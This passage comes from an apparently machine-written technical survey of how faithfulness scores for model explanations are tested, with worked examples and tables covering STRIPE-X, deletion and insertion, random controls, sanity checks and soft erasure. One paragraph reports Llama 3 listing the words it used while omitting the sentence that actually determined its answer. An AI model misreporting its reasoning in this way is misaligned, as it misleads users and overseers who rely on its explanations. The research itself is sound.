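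ROAR gives this explainer a perfect score. Once the relevant coin is removed, the switch and the other coin carry no information about the label, so a retrained model can do no better than chance. The same should hold for any score that only checks whether removing the explanation prevents prediction, because the switch doesn't help predict the label without the feature it selects. ROAR therefore fails even weak detection. So does FRESH, a related score that, in the form Puli and colleagues analyze, deletes the selected features instead of masking them.

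EVAL-X detects encoding weakly. Its score here is the average log probability that the evaluator assigns to the label. Given one coin and no switch, a perfect evaluator assigns the matching label a probability of only 0.7, because the label might depend on the other coin. The score is then $0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 = -0.441$. Showing the switch as well would give −0.325, the best possible score. But an explainer that always shows only the switch doesn't encode and scores −0.693, so EVAL-X ranks it below the encoding explanation.

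Accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues used, is even less sensitive. In the coin example, the evaluator predicts whatever the displayed coin shows and is right 90% of the time, so hiding the switch leaves accuracy the same as with all three coins. A perfect EVAL-X score rules out encoding, but the proof concerns exact probabilities, while accuracy depends only on which label is most probable. This is how Hsia and colleagues' attack can come so close to the full-text accuracy. Jethani and colleagues' 2021 experiments show a similar insensitivity. In one artificial dataset with a switch, REAL-X always selected the switch and L2X selected it for only 24.3% of the inputs, but EVAL-X got 68.6% right with REAL-X's selections and 68.4% with L2X's.

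To detect encoding strongly, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y \mid x_v = a)\bigr].$$

The penalty is the mutual information between the choice of features and the label, given the displayed values. It is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. The weight $\alpha$ is 20 in all the experiments. A perfect evaluator would give these results for the coins.

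| What the explainer displays | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch and the coin it points to | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always the first coin | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always the switch | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Only the coin the switch points to | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |

When two labels are equally common, guessing scores −0.693, and every non-encoding explanation scores at least that. A STRIPE-X score below −0.693 therefore indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate, though an encoding explanation can also score above it.

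The guarantee is weaker than the term "strong detection" suggests. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some value of $\alpha$ ranks the two correctly, but that value depends on the pair. An explanation that encodes only slightly has a tiny penalty and needs a very large $\alpha$, which also magnifies any error in estimating the penalty for explanations that don't encode. They set $\alpha$ to 20 because that value separated the cases they already knew.

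It is also debatable whether every encoding explanation should rank last. In the table, always displaying the switch ranks above displaying the coin that determined the label. Puli and colleagues would defend this order because hiding the switch can lead a user to conclude that only the coin mattered. But the switch alone gives no information about the label, so a user who wanted evidence would learn more from the coin.

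Their tests on images used composites of four squares, in which a colored square acted as a switch that determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal photograph. An explainer that showed only the relevant photograph scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for always showing the lower one. On STRIPE-X it scored worse, at −0.87 against −0.61. When limited to a single square, REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to prevent encoding, showed only the relevant photograph on every image in the dataset. In the 2021 experiments, where it could select as many features as it needed, it had always included the switch. A strict limit on explanation length can therefore reintroduce encoding.

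Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. They gave it short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by a second sentence, either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked it to predict the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.693.

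The reviews follow two templates, and the score covers only the five most common selections. Estimating the penalty requires a classifier that predicts when the explainer will select a given set of words, so each set has to occur often enough for the classifier to learn from. The penalty would be much harder to estimate in ordinary reviews, where almost every selection is unique.

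## Maps that score well without consulting the model

Some maps can score well without using the classifier at all, whereas an explainer that encodes a prediction needs at least that prediction. Researchers use such maps as controls, including random numbers, an edge detector's output, an outline of the main object, or a blob in the middle of the picture. If a control scores as well as an explanation, the score is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

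### Why an outline does well

Suppose a program divides a photograph of a dog into 100 squares. The dog covers 30 of them, but the classifier uses only the six that show the head. Its confidence in "dog" starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.15 for each head square removed. A perfect map ranks the head squares first and gets a deletion score of 0.03, where lower is better. Removing squares in random order gets 0.45 on average. A map that ranks the dog's 30 squares first, in random order, gets 0.14. That is about three quarters of the way from the random score to the perfect one, although 24 of those squares are ones the classifier doesn't use. A map that highlights the center of the image would often score fairly well, because photographers tend to put their subject there.

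AHA's maps scored well even on a vision transformer they weren't made for, which also suggests that a map can score well without consulting the model being tested. But the advantage of such maps depends on the picture. In a photograph from *XRAI* (2019) where the dog does not fill the frame, an edge map picks out many unrelated areas.

### Random maps under deletion and insertion

Gupta and colleagues scored random maps alongside real ones. In the table, "gradient × input" means each pixel's gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. The insertion test starts from a gray image.

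| Dataset | Score | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Mask search, smooth | Mask search, no smoothness penalty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deletion | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Insertion | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
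| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The random map got the best deletion score on CIFAR-10, and no map beat it by more than 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Gupta and colleagues call deletion uninformative in most of these cases. That seems right for the two CIFAR datasets but slightly too strong for ImageNet, where two of the four real maps beat the random one. The random map always got the worst insertion score.

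Both results probably have the same cause. Deleting pixels in random order and inserting them in random order produce the same kind of image, a photograph with scattered gray holes. If both tests use the same rule for replacing pixels, the two scores should therefore be equal, and they are on all three datasets. The networks' confidence drops quickly on such images, which gives the random map a good deletion score and a bad insertion score.

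Removing large patches does more damage than removing scattered pixels when the classifier has been retrained, as Song and colleagues found with bird photographs. A retrained network can work around small holes, but a network that has never encountered them may do worse with the scattered pixels. A map's shape therefore affects its score in both cases, but which shape scores better depends on the test.

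Random maps do well on some deletion tests but not others. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), which measured accuracy instead of confidence, every explanation method beat random deletion. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) gives an example in which a dedicated explanation method, raw attention weights and random numbers all got high AOPC scores. The paper proposes another score, SaCo, which checks whether groups of pixels with higher attributions also have more influence on the output. Random maps get zero on SaCo on average, but a map that only outlines the object might not.

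Random rankings are easier to beat on text. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averaged scores over several text and visual-question datasets. For attention models other than transformers, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.060, while the real methods scored between 0.248 and 0.370. For transformers, random rankings scored 0.028 and raw attention 0.136. But random words are a weak control. A list of sentiment words from a dictionary, the nearest equivalent of an object outline for film reviews, should score much better.

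Englebert and colleagues report deletion scores between 0.27 and 0.36 for eleven related methods on ResNet50, but no score for a random or smooth control map. They also found that gradient methods did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion, which they attribute to gradients picking out the pixels that most affect the output. The scattered shape of gradient maps may also be part of the reason.

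### Trivial maps and Average Drop

Some scores fail against even simpler controls. Average Drop shows the model only what the map highlights, usually by multiplying the image by the map. If $y$ is the confidence on the full image and $o$ the confidence on the highlighted version, the score for one image is

$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y},$$

and lower is better. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) tested this score with Fake-CAM, a map that gives every pixel a 1 except for a single pixel that gets a 0. The model sees almost the entire image, so almost no confidence is lost. Fake-CAM's Average Drop was 0.15% in one test and 0.38% in another.

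One response is to penalize maps that highlight too much, as the composite score ADCC does. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) got around that penalty with HalfCAM, which sets one pixel to 0, another to 1 and all the rest to 0.5. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real explanations. ROAD, which uses only the order of the pixels, gave HalfCAM a low score. HalfCAM leaves nearly all the pixels tied.

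### A score that random rankings win

In Zhou and Shah's experiments on film reviews, a random control exposed a flaw in the formula of a score. The insertion rank correlation adds words to an empty text from least to most important and measures how consistently the model's confidence rises. It is the rank correlation between the confidence at each step and the number of words added, so a steady rise gets a 1. Zhou and Shah report these averages:

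| Ranking | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.521 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.468 |
| SHAP | 0.458 |
| Beam search | 0.423 |
| Occlusion | 0.396 |
| LIME | 0.342 |

Zhou and Shah trace the problem to words that count against the prediction. These words have negative attributions, so they rank last and the program inserts them first. Confidence falls as they go in and then rises as the supporting words follow, which makes a U-shaped curve. A better explanation produces a deeper U and therefore a lower correlation. A random order mixes the two kinds of words, so on average its curve climbs fairly steadily.

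For the review "superb acting but dull", a ranking that treats "dull" as the strongest evidence for "positive" can score higher than the sensible ranking from earlier. With the sensible ranking, the program inserts "dull" first, the confidence in "positive" goes 0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, and the correlation is 0.4. The other ranking places "superb", "acting" and "but" after "dull", in that order, so the program inserts "but" first and "dull" last. If the classifier's confidence is 0.52 for "but" and 0.55 for "acting but", the sequence becomes 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.91, 0.90, and the correlation is 0.9.

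The order of the existing methods fits this diagnosis. Gradient saliency has no negative scores, so it can't systematically put opposing words last, and it comes closest to the random ranking. LIME, which had the best comprehensiveness of these methods, does worst here.

Zhou and Shah found no good fix. Ranking the words by the absolute size of their attributions barely changed the results. Earlier work had left out words with negative attributions, but an explainer could exploit this by subtracting a constant from every attribution until only the top word's is not negative. It would then get a perfect correlation whenever removing that word lowers the confidence.

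### Randomizing the model

A control map stays the same if someone swaps the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test of explanation methods. They compute a map for a trained network, replace the network's parameters with random numbers, and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. In the cascading version, they randomize the output layer first, then work down until nothing learned remains. In another version, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others alone. They ran the tests on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

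Gradient saliency and GradCAM maps changed substantially when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. Neither did Guided GradCAM maps, which are made by multiplying a guided backpropagation map by a GradCAM map.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signed scores, the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies slopes by the input, so the input's own structure appears in the map even when the slopes are meaningless.

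Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. Their analysis of a network with one layer of three-by-three filters suggests why edges appear. The gradient at a pixel depends on which filter positions around it are active. That pattern stays the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges can show up in the map even if the filters are random.

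In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. An erasure score may not detect this failure, since erasing the edges highlighted by a map removes parts of the object. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the methods that failed had performed well on other metrics.

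*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Its experiments therefore used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks trained to recognize one or the other. Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered for the label, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either method.

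A method can also easily pass the randomization test without being faithful to the model. A program that draws new random numbers each time passes, because it produces a different map for every network. A method that fails does have a problem, at least on the images tested. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity after randomization and concluded that its maps show what the model really uses. The test can't establish that, because a method that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels.

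### Overlap with regions that people marked

Other scores compare maps with regions that people have marked. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside the marked region. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that lies inside that region. A program that detects tumors could score 100% on both without running the classifier whose decisions the map is supposed to explain. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, separates these scores from deletion and insertion.

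Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether better overlap comes with better faithfulness scores. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumor, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training, and the other had an extra training term that rewards consistent GradCAM maps, so that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its map the same way. Neither version used radiologists' tumor outlines. The table gives averages over five test sets that share no patients. IROF removes whole regions of the image in order of their average importance.

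| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores rose, but of the faithfulness scores only insertion improved; deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the spread between test sets (0.06 or 0.07), so the study mostly shows no clear gain. It also used a single random seed and compared explanations of two different networks, whose best achievable scores may differ. Still, the better overlap does not show that faithfulness improved.

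This dataset calls for caution because earlier work had shown that the tumor type can be predicted from parts of the scans outside the tumor. For pituitary tumors, the ordinary network was right 94.87% of the time, but its maps hit the tumor only 7.13% of the time. The overlap scores can't establish whether those maps are wrong or correctly show that the network was using something else.

### Choosing controls

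Random pixels are the usual control for images, but they are a poor match for most explanations. A GradCAM map is a smooth blob, so it may beat scattered random pixels only because of its shape. *Making Sense of Dependence* found that sharpness affects both deletion and insertion, so a control should be about as smooth as the map it is compared with. One option is to blur random noise until it is equally smooth. Another is to score each photograph with the map that the same method made for a different photograph. This keeps the method's typical smoothness and any tendency to highlight the center, but removes what the original map showed about the photograph being scored.

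Other controls rule out other explanations for a high score. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of artificial test images, includes two edge detectors among its baselines, and *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) adds untrained networks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that edge detectors have outperformed more advanced methods on images where some features carry no information about the label but help the model cancel out noise.

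A deletion score of 0.10 means little by itself. If an equally smooth control map scores 0.11 on the same images, with the same network and replacement rule, then nearly all of the explanation's apparent success can be achieved without using the model.

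## Whether different faithfulness scores agree

An explanation can do better than a well-matched control on one faithfulness score and still do worse than another explanation on a different score. Suppose a classifier labels the review "superb, not slow" positive and responds to parts of it as follows.

| Text | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, not slow | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| not slow | 0.9 |
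| superb, not | 0.6 |
| slow | 0.5 |

One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "slow". "Superb" has the better sufficiency, 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, compared with 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for "slow" (lower is better). But "slow" has the better comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Removing "slow" leaves "superb, not" and gives 0.3, while removing "superb" leaves "not slow" and gives 0.

Both results are right about the classifier. It can make its prediction from "superb" alone, but it can also make it without that word. Removing "slow" lowers the classifier's confidence, though the word is not enough for the prediction by itself. Zhou and Shah's combined score, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, is 0 for "superb" and −0.1 for "slow". "Superb" ranks higher only because the two parts have equal weight; if comprehensiveness counted one and a half times as much, "slow" would rank higher.

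### Infidelity

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed infidelity, a score available in Captum. It is the average squared difference between the output changes predicted from an attribution and the actual changes when the input is perturbed. The score depends on which perturbations the evaluator chooses.

In "A superb, moving film", either adjective alone keeps the confidence at 0.95, and removing both lowers it to 0.50. If the perturbations remove one adjective at a time, the confidence doesn't change, so occlusion, which gives each word zero, has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values, which are 0.225 for each adjective, have an infidelity of about 0.05. If the perturbation removes both adjectives together, the Shapley values predict the drop of 0.45 exactly, and occlusion has an infidelity of about 0.20. Yeh and colleagues show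 that many existing methods optimize infidelity under some choice of perturbation. A method's top rank may therefore reflect the choice of perturbation more than the method's quality.

Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. After rescaling to probabilities, the model's output is 1.0 for the full input, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

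| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The attribution that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature does worst on the other two scores. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so reversals don't depend on what might look like a quirk of the classifier in "superb, not slow", where adding "not" to "superb" lowered the confidence.

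Reversals also happen with trained models, not only in the construction. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a convolutional network classifying the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations, LIME's ranked best on the share of words removed before the label changes and worst on sufficiency, while occlusion's had the opposite rankings.

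### Agreement between images and between scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) measured how much faithfulness scores disagree on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used one small convolutional network with 86% accuracy, four attribution methods and a Sobel edge detector. They computed AOPC in two ways, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. They also computed a single-pixel correlation, which compares each pixel's attribution with the fall in confidence when only that pixel changes.

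Their method comes from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same people alike. Here, each image takes the place of an examiner, and the question is whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

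The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, for AOPC with the 100 most relevant pixels replaced by the average color. Without the edge detector, which this score ranked low fairly consistently, the value was 0.37. With random colors instead of the average color, it was 0.13. The single-pixel correlation was never above 0.18.

With 10,000 images, the average scores are still very precise. But the method with the best average may not score best on a particular image, which is a problem for a doctor who has one scan to interpret. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed. If SHAP explains some photographs better and gradient × input explains others better, even a perfect score would rank the two methods differently from image to image.

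The next table shows how the scores correlate with one another over all the images. Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance backward through the network.

| Scores compared | Gradient saliency | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
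| AOPC, most and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, random and average color | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a *lower* AOPC is better, so the negative values in the table mean slight agreement and the 0.77 between the two removal orders means strong disagreement. SHAP mostly scores well when its top pixels are removed first on the same images where it scores badly when its bottom pixels are removed first.

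One likely reason is that the model's confidence drops quickly on some photographs whichever pixels are removed. This would also explain why, when the most relevant pixels were removed first, the scores of the different attribution methods rose and fell together from image to image, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67. Tomsett and colleagues count such correlations as a sign of reliability, but the correlations may only mean that much of an image's score depends on the image rather than the map.

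The two removal orders also gave opposite average rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the replacement color. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. Edge-like maps rank large areas of even color low, and painting over those areas with the average color removes little information.

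Negative attributions probably contributed too. Gradient × input and SHAP produce them, so removing the least relevant pixels first means starting with those that supposedly count against the class. If the network is already almost certain, removing those pixels can hardly raise its confidence, but the damage to the image can lower it. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the photographs, and both methods did worse than random overall. They did better than random on the 1,600 photographs where the network's confidence was at most 80%. Rong and colleagues later got the two removal orders to agree much better on the same dataset by changing the rule for replacing removed pixels.

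Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, so they present these results only as an illustration that scores can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of their tests, notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. For example, a score that always ranked the methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1 without measuring faithfulness.

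### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan and colleagues tried to test validity more directly. They define the diagnosticity of a score $F$ as the probability that it ranks a more faithful explanation $u$ above a less faithful one $v$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Estimating this requires pairs in which the better explanation is known. The study paired explanations from LIME, occlusion, gradient saliency and integrated gradients with random numbers, and assumed that the real explanation was nearly always the more faithful one. It used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier, with three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and two classifiers. The table gives averages over the datasets.

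| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, convolutional network (%) | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Insertion correlation | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
| Deletion correlation | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

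They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few model runs. The last row looks worse than it is because a tie counts as a failure. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get a zero.

The result for the insertion correlation is surprising, because random rankings beat every real method on a similar score in Zhou and Shah's experiments. A small difference between the formulas may explain this. Zhou and Shah correlate the confidence with the number of words inserted, while Chan and colleagues correlate it with the attributions themselves.

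Even on comprehensiveness, random numbers scored at least as high as a real explanation in nearly a quarter of the pairs. Averaging over many texts reduces this problem, but it doesn't help someone checking a single explanation. Distinguishing a real explanation from random numbers is also an easy test, so a score that passes it may still fail to distinguish LIME from SHAP.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that the real explanation in each pair is the more faithful one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. They expect $\varepsilon$ to be small but don't measure it. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would allow an error larger than the gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Madsen and colleagues found that integrated gradients did worse than random masking on some datasets. *A Causal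 Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) relies less on this assumption because it uses edited language models to establish which explanation is faithful. It also extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences.

### Differences that come from the model

Two explanations can also get different scores for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, Edin and colleagues showed with toy models that a model's inner workings affect how high or low any explanation can score. Rescaling by the highest and lowest scores possible for each model corrects for this and still allows comparisons of explanation methods on one model. But finding these limits takes a lot of computation, and Edin and colleagues call for faster scores that remain comparable across models.

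A more common correction, which takes less computation, divides the drop in confidence by the drop from blanking the whole input. In the earlier review "superb acting but dull", confidence is 0.90 for the full text and 0.50 for the empty one, so the divisor is 0.40. But removing only "superb" lowers confidence by 0.50, which gives a normalized value of 1.25. Normalized values can therefore exceed 1, because blanking the whole input doesn't always cause the largest drop. The blank input is also further from the training data than most inputs.

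The normalized form of sufficiency in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* starts from

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; f(x) - f(r)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the rationale alone and higher is better. Every rationale that keeps the confidence at or above its original level gets a 1, so this version produces ties that ERASER's sufficiency would break.

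### Soft erasure

Ordinary erasure either removes a word or keeps it, so it ignores differences in importance between words. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed soft erasure, which perturbs each word in proportion to its attribution. In a later version for chatbot-style models, a word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding in the sufficiency test and a 20% chance in the comprehensiveness test. A word that loses its embedding gets a vector of zeros instead.

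Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to compare soft scores with ordinary normalized ones. Soft erasure raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, with improvements in 16 of 18 cases. These values are far below those of Chan and colleagues, and three of the four are below one half. Ties in the normalized scores may be part of the reason. Which attribution methods came out best still depended on the score used.

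*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that soft erasure has its own confound. A method whose attributions are higher on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test, which usually brings the model's response closer to its response to the full text. The table gives results for film reviews and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a word's representation inside the network, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

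| Attributions | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (here, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers ranked second among the eight kinds of attribution in this test, presumably because they kept the most words. The same problem may have affected the diagnosticity of soft scores, since the diagnosticity test also compares real attributions with random ones.

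Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's attributions $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

Suppose one method gives the four words of "superb acting but dull" attributions of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The order is the same, but the sufficiency test would keep an average of 1.2 words for the first method and 2 for the second. With $\pi = 0.5$, the lower attributions are raised to the power of one half, which turns them into the higher ones, so both methods get the same score. This correction changes the sizes of the attributions, which are part of what soft erasure was meant to test. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

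On the film reviews, the correction moved random numbers from second place to last and Value Zeroing from last into the top two. Both changes occurred with Llama and with a second model, Mistral-7B, so the number of retained words had largely determined the earlier ranking.

The corrected comprehensiveness scores are less convincing. On SST-2, a dataset of shorter film reviews, random numbers ranked first for one model and second for the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models, but for one of them it drops to fourth if the BoolQ dataset is excluded. Scores on BoolQ dominate that model's average, reaching 2.4 because removing part of the input changed the output more than blanking all of it did.

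Some researchers respond to the disagreement by reporting several scores. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used both ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test whether explanations are equally good for sentences about women and men. A difference that appears on all four scores is less likely to come from a quirk of one formula, but this approach doesn't settle the question when the scores conflict.

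### Different scores test different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect such conflicts, because a score depends on three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the program runs the model. The assessment rule determines which responses count in the explanation's favor. The aggregation combines the results into one number. For an explanation $e$,

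$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x' \sim \nu_e}\bigl[\ell_e(f(x), f(x'))\bigr],$$

where $\nu_e$ is the distribution of altered inputs $x'$, $\ell_e$ is the assessment rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They rewrote eight scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. These are five of the eight.

| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
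| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Fall in confidence | Mean |
| AOPC | The input without its top 0, 1, 2, … features | Fall in confidence | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Fall in confidence, sign reversed | Mean |
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted change, sign reversed | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced, all of one size | Fall in confidence, paired with the total attribution of the set | Correlation |

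Different faithfulness scores test different claims about the model. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the prediction. The highlight alone doesn't show which claim is meant, so someone has to decide based on how people will use the explanation.

Measurement error can't explain the disagreement in the four-feature example, because every score is exact. More data would leave the winners unchanged, and averaging the scores would mix the answers to three questions. The opposing view, that disagreement is measurement error, fits cases like two thermometers in the same room that show different temperatures. At least one is wrong, and better instruments should bring the readings together. The reliability tests that Tomsett and colleagues borrowed were designed for this kind of problem.

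Some disagreement between scores is ordinary error, for instance when a program estimates infidelity from too few perturbations. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether disagreement caused by the choice of replacement rule is also error, or whether scores with different rules measure different things.

Their argument that the scores share one idea of faithfulness is weaker, because their format covers only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model. It also seems to exclude the test that Manna and Sett (2024) propose in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They make small changes to a text, such as synonym swaps, until the label changes, and then measure how much the explanation changed. They argue that if the label changes, the model's reasons must have changed, so a faithful explanation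 should change too, though they consider this only a necessary condition. Someone might also insist that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation. That would be a dispute about what faithfulness means, and choosing comparisons carefully would not resolve it.

### Reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to the notices in which American lenders state the principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

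The reasons given in a notice depend on the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a strong profile, at the favorable 75th percentile on every input. An applicant's credit history could be much shorter than that profile's but as long as that of people who barely qualified, and the notice might still list it as a reason for the denial. Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender didn't approve the application and help the applicant qualify. The official interpretation of the rules gives this view limited support, because it suggests a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score but also suggests one with all applicants.

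The importance of factors is harder to determine when they interact. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
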